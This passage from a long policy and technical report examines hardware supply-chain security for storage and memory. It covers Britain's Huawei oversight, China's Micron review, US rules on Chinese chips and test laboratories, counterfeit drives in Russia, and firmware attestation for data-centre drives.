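The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused the defects, and it warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The published evidence fits this explanation, since the faults were basic and widespread and much of the outdated code came from a public library that programmers use worldwide.

Huawei (2019) went further, claiming that the board's 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors. The report does not support this. The NCSC's conclusion was about the defects the centre had found, and the centre could not yet confirm that British networks were running the code it had read. A skilled attacker might also prefer to hide a backdoor among hundreds of careless mistakes, where it could look like one of them.

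Eight years of examinations by people with high security clearance and access to Huawei's source code had produced no published evidence of a deliberate backdoor. This is considerably stronger evidence in Huawei's favour than a general assurance from the company, especially against a crude backdoor that would be obvious in the source code. It is weaker evidence against a subtle one that looks like an ordinary error.

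### Why Britain still removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, the British government decided that phone companies could keep using Huawei's equipment within limits. Six months later, it ordered them to remove the equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The main change in between was in American export rules, and the centre had not found a backdoor during that time.

Huawei designed many of its own processors, but the software used to design them and the factories that made them relied on American technology. In May 2020, the United States restricted the supply of such chips to Huawei, wherever the factory was. The NCSC explained in a summary of its analysis why the restriction affected security as well as supply.

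Huawei could redesign its products around general-purpose processors from other companies. The NCSC considered this risky and, given Huawei's record, had no confidence that the company could do it safely. Huawei could instead develop chip-making tools without American technology, which would normally take decades. If it managed this in a few years, the centre would have to examine unfamiliar tools as well as the products made with them. With about 40 staff, the centre might never gain enough confidence in either.

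The sanctions might also have prevented Huawei from sending the centre the affected equipment and designs, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US Entity List. In November 2020, the centre moved to a separate company that was not on the list, though Huawei still owned the centre indirectly.

This reasoning better explains why Britain stopped buying new 5G equipment from Huawei than why it ordered companies to remove equipment they already had. The NCSC was willing to keep overseeing the older 5G equipment, which it understood fairly well. It advised against rapidly removing Huawei from all British networks, because replacing so much equipment at once would create greater risks. The long deadline and the restriction to 5G avoided some of those risks, but the NCSC's summary contains no security finding that made the older equipment unacceptable.

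Fibre broadband was a harder case because there was only one other established supplier. The NCSC accepted Huawei's new fibre equipment for a transitional period so that the country would not depend on a single company. A data centre faces a similar choice when it removes a storage supplier, because more of its drives may then run the same firmware and fail together.

### China's seven-week review of Micron

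On 31 March 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a review of Micron's products sold in the country. WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023) lists the review's legal basis as China's national security and cybersecurity laws and its rules for cybersecurity reviews. The stated aim was to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure from hidden problems in products. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated the announcement in *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) and observed that it revealed little.

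The regulator announced on 21 May that Micron had failed the review. It said Micron's products had serious network security problems that endangered critical infrastructure, and told operators of such infrastructure to stop buying them. JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) notes that the statement gave no details of the risks. Translations of the statement also differ on how serious the problems were, and Caixin's *China Says Micron Products Failed in Cybersecurity Review* (2023) calls them "relatively serious".

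Micron had said it was cooperating fully, and it acknowledged receiving the result. The US Commerce Department said the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Neither could publicly rebut the Chinese evidence, because no finding was published and nobody outside the review knew what the evidence was.

Chinese examiners may have found a flaw like those in the Crucial drives that the Radboud researchers tested, a worse one, or none. If Micron's products had a serious flaw, its customers in other countries learned nothing that would help them fix it.

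Many observers thought that China was retaliating for American restrictions on its access to advanced chips. TechHQ's *China imposes chip sales restrictions against Micron* calls the review China's most significant retaliation up to that point, and reports that no foreign chipmaker had faced such a review before. Experts quoted in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the review was an individual case that did not target any country.

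Retaliation is a plausible motive, given the timing and the choice of an American company. There may also have been a real security problem, since a government could use a genuine flaw as an excuse for a step it already wanted to take. Because the regulator withheld its evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, and the burden of proof should fall on the regulator.

Micron earned more than a tenth of its revenue in China before the review. The order could cover industries from telecommunications to transport and finance, because China defines critical infrastructure broadly, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Such companies run many servers, so the order threatened Micron's sales of server memory and drives more than its sales of chips for consumer products.

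### The American rule on Chinese laboratories

Most governments rely on private laboratories to examine imported electronics. Most of the testing for FCC approval takes place in China. On 29 October 2026, the FCC voted to stop accepting tests from any Chinese laboratory.

The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* cites FCC chairman Brendan Carr as saying that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of the devices in 2025, while laboratories in the United States tested about 4%. The ban is due to start in December 2028. It applies to laboratories and certification bodies in countries that do not give American laboratories equal treatment, so it is partly a trade measure. The FCC also simplified approval for devices tested in the United States or in countries it does not regard as a security risk.

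The vote extended a rule from May 2025, which excluded any laboratory in which an organisation on certain US security lists held at least 10%. Several dozen laboratories lost their recognition under that rule. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Votes to Block Foreign-Controlled 'Bad Labs'* (2025) reports that Huawei had run a laboratory recognised by the United States until April 2024.

Carr argued that laboratories see confidential information about products months before they go on sale, and that an untrustworthy laboratory could approve insecure equipment or steal designs. These concerns are reasonable, because a laboratory that handles a device before its release could report every test result honestly and still help an attacker study the device.

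RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* (2025) explains that the laboratories ordinarily check whether devices comply with FCC rules, for example on radio emissions. This work, however, has little to do with finding backdoors. An emissions test might detect an undocumented modem that transmits during the measurement, but it would not reveal a hidden command in a storage controller's firmware, wherever the laboratory was.

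Some of the excluded laboratories objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) quotes a state-owned laboratory in Chongqing, which argued it met international standards and posed no threat. Another said a German company controlled it. American trade groups opposed a complete ban because it would reduce the world's testing capacity. The two years before the ban takes effect leave some time to build laboratories elsewhere, but the new laboratories would have to replace most of the present capacity.

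### Access, independence and publication

Examiners who have source code can find the cause of a fault as well as the fault. When the oversight board met in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its procedure for managing software components. The NCSC then asked engineers to search the company's live development database for OpenSSL. The search revealed an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known vulnerabilities. It also showed how widespread the problem was, which a description of the procedure or a test of one finished product would not have revealed.

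This kind of access is expensive to use. In 2019, four British operators had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each one. An AI laboratory that buys from several storage companies could hardly afford a similar team for each. Large buyers could share the cost by requiring a supplier to give them all the same firmware version and let one independent group examine it.

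Ownership is a poor measure of an examiner's independence. The Banbury centre would not qualify as a test laboratory under the American rule of 2025, because Huawei owned it. Yet its staff repeatedly reported findings that embarrassed Huawei. They were able to because GCHQ had the final say over their supervision, the government controlled their security clearances, and their findings went directly to Huawei's customers. The FCC accepts results from hundreds of laboratories worldwide and cannot supervise each one so closely, which makes an ownership limit more understandable. China's reviewers had no known ties to Micron, but they worked for a government that was in a dispute with the American government.

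Publishing a review lets outsiders check what others say about it. Readers of the British reports could see that Huawei's claim about backdoors went beyond the findings, and that the board's confidence in 2015 had rested on incomplete code. Outsiders had no comparable way to check the Chinese regulator's verdict or the American denial. The British board described the types of fault and how common they were, which gave readers evidence without telling attackers how to exploit the flaws.

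A government can stop publishing such reports. No new report had appeared nearly two years after the 2021 one, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The newspaper, citing the *Telegraph*, attributed the decision not to publish to the minister then responsible. The centre continued its work, and much of the equipment it had examined was still in use.

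## Bans by country of origin

China restricted Micron without publishing its evidence, and Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks without having found a backdoor. A government can also exclude suppliers because of where they are based or who controls them, without examining their products. The United States has adopted several such measures, some of which cover the chips inside drives.

### Reasons to act without proof

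Supporters of such bans argue that a Chinese company could not refuse an order from its government. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists five Chinese laws and regulations that took effect between 2014 and 2021, covering counter-espionage, cybersecurity, intelligence, data security and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. According to the article, these rules let the state compel a company to insert a vulnerability, leave one in place or hand over data. An honest supplier could receive such an order years after a buyer had examined its products.

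The article is a short commentary rather than a legal study. Its main examples are Huawei's security flaws and the Supermicro allegations, which it treats as a warning even if they are false. Neither is an example of a company that received such an order. The laws are evidence of what the Chinese state could demand, not of what any supplier has done. A Chinese buyer could make a similar argument about American drives, since former intelligence operatives have said that the NSA could ask manufacturers for their source code.

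Supporters also argue that inspection is too weak to rely on. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes American federal purchasing rules, warns in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) that risks in a chip become much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product. The FCC adds in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that antivirus programs and firewalls are generally not designed to detect a backdoor in silicon. The microscope trial at Bochum supports the argument, since inspectors missed some changes even though they had the design files.

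The FCC's examples of compromised hardware support its case less well. They include flaws in Samsung's modems and Intel's management firmware, and malware that outside attackers put into computers' startup firmware. These cases show how much control an attacker gains by getting in below the operating system. But a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have prevented the Samsung and Intel flaws.

The third reason is dependence, which requires no backdoor. Akhter (2026), in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, argues that China could gain leverage over its customers by becoming a supplier they cannot replace. Akhter, a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, uses Apple as a precedent. After Apple came to rely on Chinese factories, it moved its Chinese customers' cloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator in 2018. In 2022 it limited a file-sharing feature that protesters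 had used, and in 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store.

Akhter is now concerned about ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM. DRAM is the working memory of computers, and many drives also contain some for their controllers. DRAM prices periodically collapse and bankrupt manufacturers. Ten companies held about 80% of the market in 1995, but Micron and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix now hold more than 90%. CXMT lost $1.2 billion in 2024 and survived with state support, so Akhter expects it to outlast commercial rivals in the next slump.

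The history of the industry makes this plausible, but the comparison with Apple is weaker. Apple also wanted to keep selling phones in China, which gave the Chinese government leverage over it apart from its factories there. A company that only bought Chinese memory would be less exposed to such pressure, as long as other suppliers were still in business.

### The objections

A ban can raise prices, provoke retaliation and leave buyers with too few suppliers. China has already used its exports as leverage. In 2025 the American government planned to put CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, on its export-control Entity List but dropped the plan during negotiations over tariffs and rare earths, according to Herald Business' *US firms eye Chinese memory chips as prices soar*. Electronics manufacturers need these metals, which come largely from China.

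A ban on Chinese companies also does nothing about flaws in other companies' products, such as the fixed password in Dell's recovery appliance. A company's name doesn't show who had access to its chips. The FCC agreed with a commenter, Chris McGuire, that one person anywhere in the design or manufacture of a chip could compromise it. According to the CSIS article, Chinese parts also reach the United States in products assembled in Vietnam, Malaysia or Mexico, which rules based on the place of final assembly would miss.

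Mondaq's *FCC “Covered List”监管升级*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, argues that the United States justifies these measures by stretching "national security" from the safety of communications to the control of supply chains. The criticism is partly fair. Dependence on one country can be a security problem, as Russia's loss of Western storage support showed. But a supplier banned for its nationality can't address the objection by opening its code to examiners, as a supplier accused of hiding a backdoor can at least try to do.

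### Federal purchases under Section 5949

Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 is the American measure that affects storage most directly. From 23 December 2027, it prohibits federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that contain chips from three Chinese companies. CXMT makes DRAM, YMTC makes flash, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes chips that other companies design.

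On 17 February 2026, the FAR Council published a proposed rule to carry out the ban, and it took comments until 20 April. The rule defines a semiconductor broadly enough to include memory chips and drive controllers. It covers anything that one of the three companies "designed, produced, or provided", so a controller designed in Taiwan but manufactured by SMIC would be covered.

The rule would not cover a controller from another Chinese designer if a factory outside China made it. Hualan, which bought Initio, is not among the three, although the government can add companies it finds to be connected to the Chinese state. For now, the rule would exclude a drive with YMTC flash and an American controller, but could allow one with South Korean flash and a Chinese-designed controller. The second drive might be riskier, because the controller determines what the server reads.

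A second part of the rule covers systems that handle intelligence, military command and similar work. For these systems, agencies could not buy a product that uses another product containing a prohibited chip. This might apply to a server that relies on a separate storage array with YMTC flash.

Under the proposed rule, sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that their products comply. They could rely on their own suppliers' certificates unless they had reason to doubt them. The FAR Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product, but decided against it because few companies use such lists and requiring them would raise costs. The rule would not require an independent audit either. The council estimated that a subcontractor's inquiry into one product would cost $380, which is enough to check records but not to open a drive.

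This makes the rule better at changing what honest companies buy than at catching dishonest ones. A seller who later found or suspected a prohibited chip would have 72 hours to report it, and the rule protects many sellers from civil liability if they report. Some contractors would also have to tell their private customers about prohibited chips. An AI laboratory could benefit from that information even if it never sold anything to the government.

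The FAR Council expects the rule to cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Companies would pay nearly all of it. Manufacturers that have to redesign products would spend an estimated $150,000 to $500,000 on each one.

Agencies may keep their existing equipment and continue to buy spare parts for it, including parts with prohibited chips. If there is no alternative to a commercial product, the ban on it would start a year later, on 23 December 2028. Agency heads could also grant renewable waivers of up to two years. These exceptions avoid a sudden shortage, but agencies could keep fitting old storage arrays with new drives from the companies that the law excludes.

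Section 5949 does not prevent a private laboratory from buying YMTC drives for its own use. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* contrasts it with Section 889, an earlier law aimed at Huawei and other telecommunications companies. Section 889 stops agencies from hiring contractors that use the listed equipment anywhere in their business, while Section 5949 has no such general ban. A laboratory that sold an AI service to an agency would probably have to check the servers that provided the service, but it is less clear whether it would also have to check the cluster that trained the model.

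### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

The Department of War (the Pentagon) keeps a separate list of companies it considers Chinese military companies, including CXMT and YMTC. The list names companies rather than types of chip. It does not stop private companies from buying from those on it, but it makes buyers wary of doing so.

The government has seemed undecided about the two memory makers. An updated list in February 2026 left them out, but the government withdrew it at the request of agencies it did not name, according to S&P Global (2026). Both companies were still listed in November. YMTC has denied links to the Chinese military, and CXMT is suing the Pentagon to overturn its designation, Wang (2026) reported at the end of August in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*.

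A buyer cannot infer much about a chip's safety from this list, since the chips did not change between the old list, the draft and the withdrawal. But the uncertainty matters commercially, because a company that redesigns a product around CXMT memory might have to redesign it again if the list changes.

### The FCC's ban on components

In July 2026, the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment. Until recently, a company on the list could not get approval for its own equipment but could still sell chips to other manufacturers. The FCC closed most of this gap in an order it adopted on 22 July. It now refuses to approve a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a listed company if it would have refused the same device made by that company.

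The FCC defines a logic-bearing component as one that uses digital techniques and timing signals of more than 9,000 pulses per second, or that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. Its examples of data processing include storage and retrieval. A drive controller clearly qualifies, and memory chips appear to as well. Exempt parts include housings, simple resistors and plain battery cells, though a battery management system would probably count as logic-bearing.

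Industry groups objected that the term was vague and would cover harmless parts. One group, CTIA, wanted the rule to apply only to components that can route or read users' data. The FCC replied that a compromised encryption chip might do neither and still cause harm after lying dormant for years. It also argued that the manufacturer should pay to check its suppliers, since the people who buy a device cannot inspect the chips inside. This argument fits drives well, because their buyers cannot inspect the chips either.

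In practice, the rule restricts much less storage hardware than its definition suggests. YMTC, CXMT and SMIC are subject to Section 5949, but that does not put them on the Covered List. McGuire asked the FCC to add them, but the FCC replied that it had no authority to do so on its own initiative. Another body, such as a national security agency, would first have to make a finding about their equipment.

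Even for a listed company, whether the FCC's ban applies depends on the type of device. For Huawei, the ban covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. If a drive maker used a Huawei controller, the FCC would have to decide whether the drive belonged to either category, and an ordinary data-centre drive may not.

The FCC also left out firmware and other software, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. That is a serious gap, since the Equation Group altered drives through their firmware alone. The rule applies only to new approvals, so manufacturers can keep selling models that the FCC has already approved.

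The rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and the FCC announced the first refusals on 22 October. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the refusals were for a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, both with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Neither is storage equipment. The announcement concerned the chips' maker, and the reported reasons did not include a backdoor found in either device.

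Manufacturers may struggle to comply because there is no complete list of barred component makers. The Covered List includes the subsidiaries of the companies on it, but Huawei did not include HiSilicon in its 2023 filing of subsidiaries. A drive maker that buys a controller through a distributor would have to find out for itself who owns the controller's maker, as buyers of Initio's chips would have had to do.

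| Measure | Does it cover memory chips? | Does it cover drive controllers? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5949 | Yes, from YMTC, CXMT or SMIC | Yes, if one of the three designed, made or supplied them | The ban on federal purchases starts in December 2027 |
| Pentagon list | It names CXMT and YMTC, whatever they make | Only through the companies it names | CXMT is challenging its listing in court |
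| FCC component rule | Apparently, but YMTC and CXMT are not on the Covered List | Yes, from listed companies and in certain devices | In force since 13 October |
| Draft data-centre ban | Not in the version Reuters described | Not in the version Reuters described | Officials could still change or drop it |

### The draft ban on data-centre equipment

In August 2026, some reports suggested that the FCC would soon ban Chinese storage equipment as well. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) cited four unnamed people who described a ban on importing new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back so that data can travel between machines through fibre-optic cables. The ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. Officials hoped to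 publish it by the end of the year, but the sources stressed that the FCC could still change or abandon it.

*Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cites three industry officials who also described the draft as covering transceivers. *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (Leong, 2026) lists servers and storage arrays too, but attributes this to people familiar with the draft without saying who they were or how many. The two reports with clearer sourcing agree on the narrower scope, so the draft probably did not include storage. Reuters' headline referred to "data center devices", which may have helped the broader version spread.

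Chinese transceivers had avoided the FCC's restrictions by mid-September (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). On 10 November, The Legal 500 listed four restricted categories of foreign-made products: drones, consumer routers, certain inverters and advanced robots. The list did not include transceivers or storage equipment. It is unclear whether officials have dropped the plan to restrict transceivers or only delayed it.

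A lack of substitutes could be one reason for delay. Chinese companies have about 56% of the world's capacity to make optical modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. Leong expected a ban to raise costs and lengthen delivery times, especially for smaller cloud companies with less bargaining power. The proposed ban covered only new models, which would have reduced the disruption but left existing devices in place.

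### The price of excluding Chinese memory

The memory shortage of 2026 has made it much harder to reject suppliers. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an expensive kind of DRAM made of stacked chips. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that manufacturers moved production to HBM and so reduced their output of ordinary DRAM. DRAM and flash prices rose more than sevenfold in the year to February, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Wire China, a business magazine.

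The three large DRAM makers are earning very high profits as a result. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) puts SK Hynix's third-quarter operating margin at almost 80%. Customers are paying more. Dell expected to raise its PC prices by 15% to 20%, and S&P Global reported that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering buying from Chinese memory makers for the first time.

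CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. YMTC ranked third in flash shipments in the second quarter. YMTC may become more important than CXMT for data centres, because Counterpoint expects server products to provide nearly 39% of YMTC's revenue by 2028, compared with almost none in 2024. If that happens, a buyer that refuses YMTC flash will give up more than it does today.

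Excluding CXMT has a smaller immediate effect on American buyers than its market share suggests. CXMT had about 7.7% of the world market in 2025, but only 3% of its revenue came from outside China and Hong Kong, so its sales elsewhere were roughly 0.2% of the world market. It may also have little memory to spare, because Chinese customers face the same shortage. American buyers mainly lose the extra supply and bargaining power they could have had later.

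That later supply could be large, since Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT could have about 15% of the world's DRAM production capacity by 2028. Laila Khawaja of the research company Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that Chinese makers could affect world prices just by winning customers at home. South Korean memory that Chinese buyers no longer needed would be available to others, so American buyers might get some relief without using Chinese chips.

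Chinese suppliers cannot yet relieve the most severe shortage in AI hardware, which is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory attached to accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can produce HBM in volume. An AI laboratory that accepted Chinese memory would save only on drives and ordinary server memory.

### Who should be allowed to buy it

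In November 2026, CSIS proposed basing decisions on how the hardware is used. Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, weighs companies' immediate need for memory against longer-term concerns. According to a Vietnamese summary, Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ*, the main conclusions are that the shortage could last until 2030 and that buying from China would bring cybersecurity risks, legal trouble over export controls, and dependence.

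CSIS recommends keeping Chinese memory chips out of government systems, defence and critical infrastructure, and strictly controlling them in cars, medical equipment and connected devices. It would consider allowing them, within limits, in consumer electronics sold outside the United States. In the longer term, it recommends more independent technical testing and closer cooperation with countries such as South Korea and Japan.

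Sorting by use makes sense because the same chip can do far more damage in a military data centre than in a games console. China made a similar distinction when it barred Micron's products only from critical infrastructure. An AI laboratory, however, will have difficulty telling which group its training cluster belongs to. A private cluster might not legally count as critical infrastructure, even if its model weights were worth stealing for a foreign government.

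*Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reaches a similar conclusion about consumer products but is more open to purchases from CXMT. It favours letting American companies use Chinese memory in products for the Chinese market, partly because this would lower prices elsewhere. Apple has offered to use CXMT's chips only in such products. Akhter opposes even this, because Apple's approval would help CXMT win customers around the world.

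The two sides are mostly arguing about industrial power, and there Akhter's concern about the next slump deserves weight. But it is not urgent while CXMT's rivals are making record profits, and governments could support those rivals directly if prices collapsed. Akhter also discloses that Microsoft, Akhter's employer, benefits from cheaper memory, so the argument for exclusion conflicts with the company's short-term interest.

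Excluding Chinese memory chips is a weak defence against backdoors, because a memory chip on its own is poorly suited to espionage. A buyer could pair Chinese flash with a controller from a more trusted supplier and encrypt the data before it reaches the drive. This would make theft and unnoticed alteration much harder, although it would not prevent many chips from failing at once. There is a stronger case for excluding complete Chinese drives, which include the controller.

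The US Army has warned that strict limits on Chinese equipment could stop defence data centres from being built. In June 2026, members of Congress had two proposals to restrict such equipment. A senior Army official told reporters that American industry did not yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026).

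The official spoke anonymously, and the Army had a reason to stress the difficulties because it wanted private companies to invest in data centres on its bases. Allied countries might also supply parts that American companies do not. Still, the warning came from an organisation with good reason to fear Chinese espionage. A rule that requires unavailable parts will lead to either many waivers or fewer data centres.

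### Counterfeit parts in Russia

Buyers who lose official suppliers but still need their products can end up with counterfeits, as has happened in Russia. About 70% of Russian companies' computing infrastructure is still foreign, and it needs spare parts that Western manufacturers no longer sell there. Kommersant's *Контрафакт в деталях* ("Counterfeits in the Parts") reports that K2Tech, a Russian company that installs and maintains such equipment, tested 2,500 parts in 2025 and judged 18.2% of them counterfeit.

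The sample included memory modules, drives, batteries and other parts for storage systems, but no network equipment. Parts for Dell EMC's storage systems were the most common fakes, at 22% of cases, followed by parts for Lenovo equipment at 21%. K2Tech's experts said Dell EMC ranked first because Russian companies use its systems so widely.

The crudest fakes had mistakes on their labels or used the wrong materials. The most elaborate had rewritten firmware and usually imitated drives for storage arrays. These drives either never worked or soon failed. Some arrays accept only drives with the array maker's own firmware, so a counterfeiter has a commercial reason to change what a cheaper drive reports about itself.

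Nothing in the tests points to espionage, but the fakes show that drives with unauthorised firmware are entering the spare-parts trade. A spy could use the same route to supply drives with backdoors, and would take more care that they worked.

The figure of 18.2% is a rough guide at best. K2Tech sells maintenance and benefits if customers fear parts from other sources. The published results do not show how it chose the 2,500 parts, and a company that tests mostly suspicious deliveries will find more fakes than one that tests at random. Sergey Matusevich of the software company Artezio, citing laboratory data, put the share of counterfeits in foreign server and network equipment at nearly 80%. His figure includes network equipment, which may explain part of the difference, but the two estimates are too far apart to both be right about the same market.

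Matusevich also said that fakes had become so good that only laboratory or load tests could reliably identify them. Parts that inspectors would have rejected by eye a year earlier were now reaching customers' systems and going unnoticed until they failed. The operator of a storage array could discover several bad drives during a rebuild, when the remaining copies of the data are already under strain.

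Russia's import rules may worsen the risk of counterfeits. On 27 May 2026, an order from the Ministry of Industry and Trade removed servers, storage systems and drives made by many brands, including HP, Cisco and IBM, from the list of goods that Russians may import without the manufacturer's consent. Sergey Stetsyuk of K2Tech predicted that suppliers would look for ways around the order and that counterfeits would increase. K2Tech has an interest in that forecast, but the reasoning is sound because customers still need the parts and the order closes a legal source of genuine ones.

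American buyers are in a much better position because they still have official suppliers, but a long shortage can push them towards unfamiliar sellers too. Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide told The Wire China that many customers would take any memory they could get. A buyer that rejects a Chinese drive sold directly by its manufacturer, then buys a well-known brand from an unknown broker, may have increased its risk. It would need to check the seller's source and the drive's firmware as well as the name on the label.

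## Checking drive firmware and protecting data from the drive

A buyer who can't be sure of a drive can check, each time it starts, that it runs the firmware its maker released. The drives that the Equation Group altered had no such check, but many newer drives do. This approach still depends on the maker being honest. The buyer can instead assume the drive is compromised and protect the data before sending it to the drive. That removes the need to trust the maker, but it can't ensure that the drive will return the data.

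### From power-on to the first read

A modern storage controller is a complex computer. The Bravera SC6, a controller for AI and cloud storage that Marvell expected to begin sampling in late 2026, has 15 processor cores. A dedicated processor behind a secure boundary handles its security functions. When a controller powers on, code in its read-only memory runs first and loads the rest of the firmware, usually from a small flash chip.

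The first check is the firmware's signature. The maker signs a hash of the firmware with a private key, and the drive uses the matching public key to reject anything the maker did not sign. Seagate's *Trusted Life Cycle for Product Authenticity* says firmware protection is standard on all the company's hard disks. Western Digital's *WD Advances Next-Generation Trusted Infrastructure with Industry’s First Post-Quantum Cryptography Hard Drives* (2026) announced disks with two firmware signatures, one of an established type and one designed to resist quantum computers, which might one day forge the older type. Several large cloud companies were testing these disks in May 2026.

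The startup code is the drive's root of trust, so a flaw in it can undermine every later check. The Radboud researchers used such a flaw to bypass a controller's signature check.

In the next step, measurement, the root of trust calculates a hash of the firmware before it runs and stores the result where the firmware cannot change it. If the firmware measured itself, a backdoored version could report the hash of the genuine one.

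The drive can then send the measurement to the server in a signed report, which is called attestation. Drives increasingly do this through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for checking components. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, describe the exchange:

1. The server and the drive agree on a protocol version, optional features and encryption methods.
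2. The server fetches the drive's certificate, which links the drive's public key to its maker.
3. The server sends a challenge, and the drive answers with a signature that only the holder of the private key could make. A counterfeit drive with a copied certificate would fail here.
4. The server requests the measurements, normally with a signature.
5. The two can also agree on a shared key and encrypt everything they exchange afterwards.

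In the version of SPDM that Alves and colleagues tested, only the first step is mandatory. A drive could therefore comply without providing any measurements, so a buyer should ask specifically for signed measurements.

The server also needs the expected hashes. Solidigm, which makes data-centre SSDs, publishes them in signed files for its D7-PS1010 and D7-PS1030 drives. An operator has to pick the file that matches the drive's model, form factor, firmware version and capacity, according to Solidigm's *D7-PS10xx Device Attestation Reference Manifests*. If the drive's hashes differ from those in the file, the operator can keep the drive out of service. The files may leave out settings that vary between drives, so a match does not confirm every setting.

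Attestation at startup also reveals little about what happens later. A hash taken at startup would not have revealed the diagnostic command that changed a running controller's memory in the Radboud audit. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues warn in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) that an attacker who controls a server's operating system could reconfigure a device or replace its firmware after the device has passed a check.

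### Recovery from bad firmware

The US standards agency NIST covers these checks in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, SP 800-193 (Regenscheid, 2018). The guidelines set three aims: protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that occur anyway, and recovering quickly and securely. Signatures help with protection, and measurements help with detection. The guidance is meant for buyers as well as manufacturers, so a laboratory could use it when writing a purchase contract.

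A server's recovery system may not repair its drives. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* notes that a hard disk controller can have separate firmware and may need its own chain of trust, in which each piece of code checks the next.

Drives already have some means of recovery, because updates sometimes fail even without tampering. Cain and Yung (2022) list several in *SSD Firmware Resilience Approaches and Challenges to Protect Against Emerging Threats*. A drive may keep firmware in more than one slot, with spare copies in each, and switch to another slot if the current one fails. A drive at the end of its life may go into a read-only mode so that the owner can copy the data off. These features differ between manufacturers, and Cain and Yung leave open what an owner should do if none of them works.

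Spare copies of the firmware help against damage more than against a backdoor. If the maker's firmware contains a backdoor, every copy may contain it. An older copy may also have flaws that the maker has since fixed, and an attacker could try to force the drive to return to that version. Western Digital includes safeguards against such rollbacks in its new disks.

### What SPDM costs

Alves and colleagues measured how much time SPDM takes in an emulator because they could not buy hardware that supported it. They first tested each message 100 times with a simple simulated device. Fetching and checking the certificate took the server 17.4 milliseconds, agreeing on a key took 13.5, and retrieving five measurements together took 7.9. They then added SPDM to a simulated disk, and the computer took 66 milliseconds longer to start, up from 3.48 to 3.55 seconds. Startup times varied by much more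 than that between runs, but the increase is consistent with the times measured for the individual messages.

Encrypting the traffic between the server and the disk was far more expensive:

| Test | Without SPDM | With SPDM encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading | 3.9 GB/s | 28 MB/s |
| Sequential writing in large blocks | 147 MB/s | 47 MB/s |
| Random reading, operations per second | 20,200 | 5,060 |
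| Mixed random reading and writing, reads per second | 23.2 | 22.9 |

In the mixed test, the disk was so slow that encryption made no measurable difference. Writing checkpoints is more like the sequential tests. Each of Lablup's 63 servers wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint in 18 seconds. At 47 megabytes per second, that would take more than seven minutes.

A real drive should perform much better, because the simulated disk encrypted everything in software and a drive can use dedicated circuits. The operator can also use attestation without the encrypted channel. Attestation then adds a fraction of a second to startup, which is negligible for a training server that runs for weeks.

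Even with the encrypted channel, the drive could read the data, because the channel protects data only on the cable and the drive decrypts whatever arrives. Alves and colleagues stress that SPDM does not replace disk encryption.

### Caliptra and the drives that use these checks

Most roots of trust are proprietary, so buyers have to trust that they are well made. Caliptra is an open alternative, a circuit design with firmware that any chip maker can build into a product. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip.

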